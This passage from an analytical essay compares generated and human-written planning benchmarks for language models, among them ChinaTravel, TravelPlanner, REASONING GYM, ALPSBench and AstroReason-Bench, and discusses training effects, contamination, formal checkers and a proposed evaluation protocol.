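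The ChinaTravel scores are harder to interpret because they are in the wrong order. The "easy" requests, with only one extra constraint each, have the lowest scores, and requests from real people have the highest. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ChinaTravel* that language models working alone met the requirements of only 2.6 percent of the human requests. An untrained 30-billion-parameter model is unlikely to reach 87 percent on the same test, so Zhao and colleagues probably ran or marked it differently. Comparisons between their own columns may still hold.

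### Why the generated problems taught more

Zhao and colleagues designed the generated problems to have one clearly best answer wherever possible, so the two training sets differed in more than who wrote them. They also trained a copy of the model on generated problems with less emphasis on a single best answer, and evaluated all the copies on three general instruction-following tests. The average score was 38.7 percent before training, 39.5 percent after the looser generated problems, 41.8 percent after the human-written ones and 45.8 percent after the main generated set. Most of the four-point gap between the last two comes from a single test, Collie, which requires text that meets exact constraints.

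Training on an early batch of generated problems gave even worse results. The batch had about 1,000 examples, more than three times as many as the final set, but it brought no clear gains and lowered scores on general tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problems had too many acceptable answers and that the marking was too lenient, though they say this needs more systematic experiments. One useful experiment would be to ask the annotators for problems with a single best answer, which would separate the effect of definite answers from the effect of generation.

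Difficulty may matter as much. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem, eight in this case, and makes the better ones more likely in future. If an answer earns either full reward or none, the model learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. With a success rate of p, the chance of such a mixture in eight attempts is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

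This is 99 percent at p = 0.5, about 64 percent at p = 0.12 and 8 percent at p = 0.01. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a problem far beyond its level.

The PlanningBench loop tunes difficulty to the Responder, the model that attempts each draft. For the evaluation set, the Responder was Qwen-A3B-30B, the same model that Zhao and colleagues trained. They don't name a separate Responder for the training set, so the loop may have tuned that set to the same model too. The annotators had no such feedback. The experiment may therefore have compared problems tuned to this model with untuned ones, and the annotators might have closed some of the gap if they had tested their drafts on the model.

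The two travel benchmarks also overlap with PlanningBench, whose 32 task types include travel itineraries, with variants such as a three-day short trip. The generated set may have included some of these, while the annotators worked without the list of task types.

Even a perfectly controlled version of this experiment would mainly measure how useful the problems are for training. Training problems are good if practice on them raises a model's scores elsewhere, while test problems are good if they rank models by how well they would perform on the tasks that matter. A thousand variations on one useful trick could be excellent training material but a very narrow test. To compare the two kinds of problem as tests, researchers would have to give both to a range of models and check which ranking better predicts performance on real planning work. Zhao and colleagues didn't do this, but they did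 rely on other groups' collections to show that their training had worked, which is a reason to keep such collections.

### A public generator is also a training set

If a few hundred generated problems can raise scores this much, anyone who publishes a generator for testing also publishes training material. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators with matching checkers, specifically for training. It covers algebra, logic, graphs, games and puzzles, with adjustable difficulty. *TRON* (2026) lists SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE as similar sources and adds 520 generators of visual problems.

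Stojanovski and colleagues write that their approach "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two generated problems are identical. This claim is too strong, since some families, such as the Game of 24, have so few distinct problems that a model could still memorize answers. More importantly, a model can learn to solve a whole family of problems without seeing the same one twice.

Their own experiments show this kind of learning. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several tasks from one category and tested it on a held-out task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0 to 16.7 percent in algebra and from 89.7 to 96.0 percent in arithmetic. In games it rose from zero to 3.3 percent, which is fewer than two of the 50 test problems. Some of the skill carried over to other categories. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 percent, but training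 on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

Results on outside tests were mixed. After training on the mathematical generators, the same model improved from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama 3.2, another small model, gained 1.1 points, and both models gained half a point on the school problems in GSM8K. These three smaller gains are within the margin of error.

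Practice on generated problems can therefore produce real skill, and it would be wrong to dismiss a practised model's high score as cheating. But how far the skill carries over to other domains is unpredictable. The model that Belcamino and colleagues trained did not carry its skill over to either of the two domains it had not practised.

Suppose two models each solve 60 percent of the problems from a generator. One developer then trains on that generator, and its model reaches 90 percent. That model will lead by 30 points on problems generated from new random seeds, which is a correct result for this family of problems. Its lead on another family could be 30 points or zero. Changing the seeds or the difficulty won't show which, because the developer can train on those variations too. To find out, the evaluator needs somebody to invent a family that neither developer could have trained on.

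### Requests that nobody put on the list

A benchmark known for careful curation may be partly generated. TravelPlanner sorts its 1,225 requests into nine groups by length of trip and number of constraints, and people annotated plans for the 45 training requests. But Shao and colleagues point out that the requests came from templates, which a language model put into words. The requests cover only five kinds of personal requirement: total budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. Within months of TravelPlanner's release, another group used a language model to extract the constraints and a formal solver to find the plan. This method succeeded on 97 percent of requests, compared with 4 percent for a language model alone.

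ChinaTravel began in much the same way, with real data on ten Chinese cities, including 5,770 trains and 4,655 restaurants. A program combined requirements at random, and a language model turned them into requests. This produced 15 types of constraint.

Shao and colleagues then asked people what they wanted from a trip. They collected more than 250 requests through questionnaires, of which 154 passed quality control, and 1,000 more through a larger survey. The 1,000 requests contained 100 types of constraint, 85 of them new. The original program could never have produced those 85, because it could only combine items from its makers' list.

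People also left some requirements unstated. One request mentions a family "traveling with children who cannot eat spicy food", which the benchmark encodes as a rule against Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. "Local cuisine" means Benbang dishes in Shanghai but something else in Beijing. In 78.4 percent of the formal constraints for the 1,000 requests, the model has to infer a place or category that the traveller didn't name. The best combination of language model and formal reasoning satisfied 37.0 percent of the human requests, compared with 97 percent on TravelPlanner. The systems and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that templated requests left out much of the difficulty of understanding what people want.

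Although the requests are realistic and informally worded, a program still checks the answers, so an LLM judge isn't necessary. Shao and colleagues wrote a small formal language for these checks. To enforce a limit of 1,000 yuan on meals, for instance, the checker adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and compares the total with the limit. New kinds of requirement can combine the same basic parts, so each one needs only a few lines of code.

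*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which introduced TravelBench, also starts from real users' requests. It adds requests that the available tools can't fulfil, and others where the model has to ask about unstated preferences. Generators can also create impossible problems, but only of the kinds their designers have thought of.

### New rules and expert knowledge

Survey answers can supply new requirements, but a new planning domain also needs rules for how its world works. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 such domains by hand in PDDL, on subjects such as recycling, firefighting and running a coffee shop. Every domain had to pass a parser, use clear names and come with solvable problems. It also had to work differently from known domains, so a renamed Blocksworld would not qualify. The harder domains include limited supplies, objects that rotate in three dimensions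 and actions whose effects depend on the situation. Some took many rounds of revision.

Tantakoun and colleagues used these domains to test whether models can write PDDL rules, rather than plan. Models received a description of each domain and had to write its actions. In the easy and medium groups, almost everything the stronger models wrote was valid PDDL. To check whether the rules were also correct, the researchers had a planner find up to 100 plans for each of two problems, first with the model's rules and then with the original ones. A domain matched if each set of plans worked under the other set of rules. GPT-5-mini did best, matching 5 of 16 domains.

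This shows that valid syntax is a poor guide to whether the rules are correct, at least for models of that generation. It doesn't show that novelty caused the errors, because the study has no matching set of familiar domains. The claim that the 24 domains have new structures also depends on their makers' judgement.

Knowledge of what makes a plan workable is scarce in specialised fields. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on satellite operations. Four of its original five task families come from a generator, which draws 10 to 100 real satellites from archived orbital data and picks targets from a database of over 40,000 cities, excluding those outside the latitudes the satellites can reach. The generator varies difficulty by changing the ratio of satellites to targets, from about four satellites per target in one family to one per target in another.

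The generator can do this only because experts have specified the rules. To measure the height of the ground, for example, a satellite operator needs two pictures of the same place, from sufficiently different directions but close enough in time. The satellite also needs time to turn between targets. For a turn through angle θ, with maximum speed ω and acceleration α, the benchmark uses

t = 2√(θ/α) if θ < ω²/α, and t = θ/ω + ω/α otherwise

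The first formula applies to short turns, in which the satellite must start braking before reaching full speed. With an illustrative top speed of 1 degree per second and an acceleration of 0.5 degrees per second squared, a 30-degree turn takes 32 seconds, plus settling time. A plan allowing only 20 seconds would look reasonable to most readers but would fail in orbit. A language model writing everyday problems could easily leave out such a rule, and an LLM judge with the same gap in its knowledge would not detect the omission.

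In the first version, from January 2026, all six tested models did much worse than specialised solvers at sharing out antenna time between space missions. They typically left 53 to 59 percent of the requested time unmet, compared with 30 percent for the best solver. A later revision, named AstroAgentBench, has seven families and newer models, and the best systems came close to the reference solvers or beat them in several families. Wang and colleagues caution that the reference solutions are not proven optimal, so a plan that beats them may still not be the best possible.

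### Cost, checking and repair

Once a generator for a formal domain exists, producing another thousand problems takes almost no effort. Collecting requests from people still takes a lot of work. Quality control removed about four in ten responses from ChinaTravel's first survey, and each remaining request needed a formal translation. PlanningBench's pipeline falls in between, since people still had to revise some of its problems.

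The ability to generate many problems is less useful when models are expensive to run. AstroAgentBench's generators could have produced thousands of cases, but its evaluation used only 35, five per family. Wang and colleagues give the price of model calls as the main reason. If an evaluator can afford only 35 runs, it makes sense to spend effort on choosing and checking those cases.

A person can read all of a hand-written set of 24 domains or 45 reference plans, but not a million generated problems. For those, an auditor has to check the generator's code, examine a sample and trust the validator for the rest. This works well for mistakes that a program can define, and less well for problems that are legal but absurd, such as an itinerary with five museum visits before breakfast.

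Keeping a benchmark's answer key secret makes it harder to inspect. Tantakoun and colleagues plan to publish the descriptions of their domains but keep the correct PDDL on a private server, where researchers can submit answers for scoring. This would protect against leaks, but outsiders would have trouble finding mistakes like the travel-day ambiguity in Natural Plan, which researchers found only because they could compare the answers with the key.

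One repair to a generator can fix a whole family of problems, while evaluators have to correct a hand-written list item by item. However, the repaired generator may produce different problems from the same seed, so earlier scores would be for a different test. With a fixed list, evaluators can often correct the answer key and re-mark saved answers. If the wording of a problem changes, models have to answer it again, whether it was hand-written or generated.

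A fixed list also makes it easier to compare scores over time. Models tested a year apart can be given identical problems, which allows a paired comparison. A new draw of problems adds noise and may be harder or easier than the old one. Even on a fixed list, realistic tasks can change because train times and hotel prices do. TravelBench therefore stores the results of real tool calls, so that every model gets the same information.

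A benchmark that takes a long time to saturate is not necessarily a good one, and the saturation survey by Akhtar and colleagues was inconclusive on whether expert curation delays saturation.

### Objections to clean tests

Katz and colleagues want research on language models to follow the standards of classical planning, with exact problem definitions and independent checking. They answer three objections to this position.

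One objection is that real tasks are often underspecified, and the reply is that researchers should define them. ChinaTravel shows that this can work, because its makers collected informal requests and then formalised them. But the formal version can be stricter or looser than the request. For example, a rule that excludes Sichuan restaurants because a family's children can't eat spicy food may rule out one with suitable mild dishes and allow another restaurant that serves only spicy ones. A good human adviser would ask the family or look at the menu. Fully specifying the task also removes the need to ask questions, and asking them is one of the abilities that TravelBench is meant to test. Defining the task lets researchers measure planning once the goal is settled, but settling the goal is part of the work in real tasks.

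Another objection is that practical success matters more than guarantees. If a validator checks every answer, an unreliable model can keep trying until one passes. Katz and colleagues reply that valid plans may be so rare that this takes far too many attempts. The arithmetic supports this reply for weak models. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time and one wrong step makes the plan invalid, it needs about 87 attempts on average for a 20-step plan and about 7,500 for a 40-step plan. At 99 percent per step, however, it needs only about 1.5 attempts for a 40-step plan, so the strength of the reply depends on the model's reliability. Katz and colleagues also ask researchers to report the number of attempts and the share that pass, which would let readers judge whether the reply holds for each system.

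The last objection is that contamination is unavoidable, so evaluators should replace clean public tests with harder, more realistic ones. Katz and colleagues agree that tests need fresh problems, but besides their warning about model-based judging, they object that harder tests often combine many abilities into one score, so nobody can tell what a low score means.

AstroAgentBench is partly a counterexample, because it is hard and realistic but still has an exact checker. In one run, an agent tested its imaging schedule with its own code, found no problems and submitted it. The official checker rejected the schedule, which scored zero.

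The warning about mixed abilities applies here. Of the 175 runs, 12.6 percent ended with an invalid submission, and another 9.1 percent produced a valid plan worth nothing. These failures can come from misreading the task, modelling the orbits wrongly or searching badly. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so Wang and colleagues had to read the records of individual runs to identify them.

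Katz and colleagues recommend reporting results for each stage or using variants that isolate one ability. That helps with diagnosis, but someone choosing a system for satellite operations needs to know whether the whole process works. A model could do well at each stage separately and still fail when its early mistakes carry over into later stages. Replacing the realistic test with isolated tests, or the reverse, therefore loses information.

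### How the planning competition combines the two

The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, has long combined hand-written domains with generated problems. According to Katz and colleagues, participants submit their planners before they see the test domains. The organisers then run all the planners on the same hardware, with the same time and memory limits. Because the aim is to test planners on unseen problems, the organisers have to introduce new domains for every edition.

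Most hand-written domains simplify a real-life problem, and many were also chosen to target a known weakness. Gripper, with its interchangeable balls, exposed a weakness of forward search, and researchers responded with methods for skipping equivalent states. A generator with random settings would probably not have singled out that weakness.

Organisers decide what to test, then use programs to generate many instances in each domain, scaled so that some are easy and others challenge the best current planners. Later editions used a more uniform number of instances per domain, and Autoscale can now choose their sizes.

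The competition's solution works only temporarily, because its domains become public afterwards. When Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems from the 2023 edition's domains, the domains themselves were no longer new. In a language-model version of the competition, testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers would also send the new problems to that developer, so each domain would be reliably unseen only the first time it was used.

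### A combined protocol

The evidence so far suggests a protocol in which each part guards against a different weakness.

| Part | What it guards against | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| New domains for each round, written after developers have finalised their models | Practice on a whole family of problems | The planning competition, for classical planners; ALPSBench, once, for writing rules |
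| Fresh seeds for old and new domains | Recalled answers | Corrêa and colleagues, in eight known domains |
| A frozen subset that every model takes in every round | Unnoticed changes in difficulty between rounds | PlanBench's 600 problems, informally |
| Published generator versions, settings and, after the round, seeds | Results that nobody can repeat or correct | Public generators for more than 60 PDDL domains |

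Each part has been tried before, but the full combination appears to be untested on language models. Tantakoun and colleagues propose something close to it. They plan to keep the answers private, add new domains regularly and include hidden markers that would help show whether a model had trained on the material. They had not yet launched the scoring server when they described it.

The frozen subset would probably leak, but it can still be useful. Suppose that an old model, released before the subset became public, solves 60 percent of both the frozen problems and a fresh set. A new model solves 85 percent of the frozen problems and 75 percent of the fresh ones. The old model's equal scores suggest that the sets are about equally hard, so the new model's extra 10 points on the frozen set suggest leaked answers. With 500 problems in each set, and assuming the four scores are independent, the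 margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 7.8 points, so the method would miss a leak that raised scores by only a few points. It also requires the old model to stay available, which favours models whose weights anyone can download.

Keeping old versions of the generator matters for a similar reason. If a later round uses a corrected generator, evaluators can run the old model on problems from both versions and measure how much the correction changed its score.

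The number of new domains limits how precisely a single round can measure success rates. If success rates vary between domains with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier variance example, eight new domains give a standard error of at least 7 points, however many problems each domain contains. Twenty-four domains, as in ALPSBench, would reduce it to about 4 points. Language models could draft more domains, but the ALPSBench results suggest that a draft can pass the parser and still have rules that differ from its English description. Someone would have to check every draft before using it in a test, even if current models make fewer such mistakes than GPT-5-mini did.
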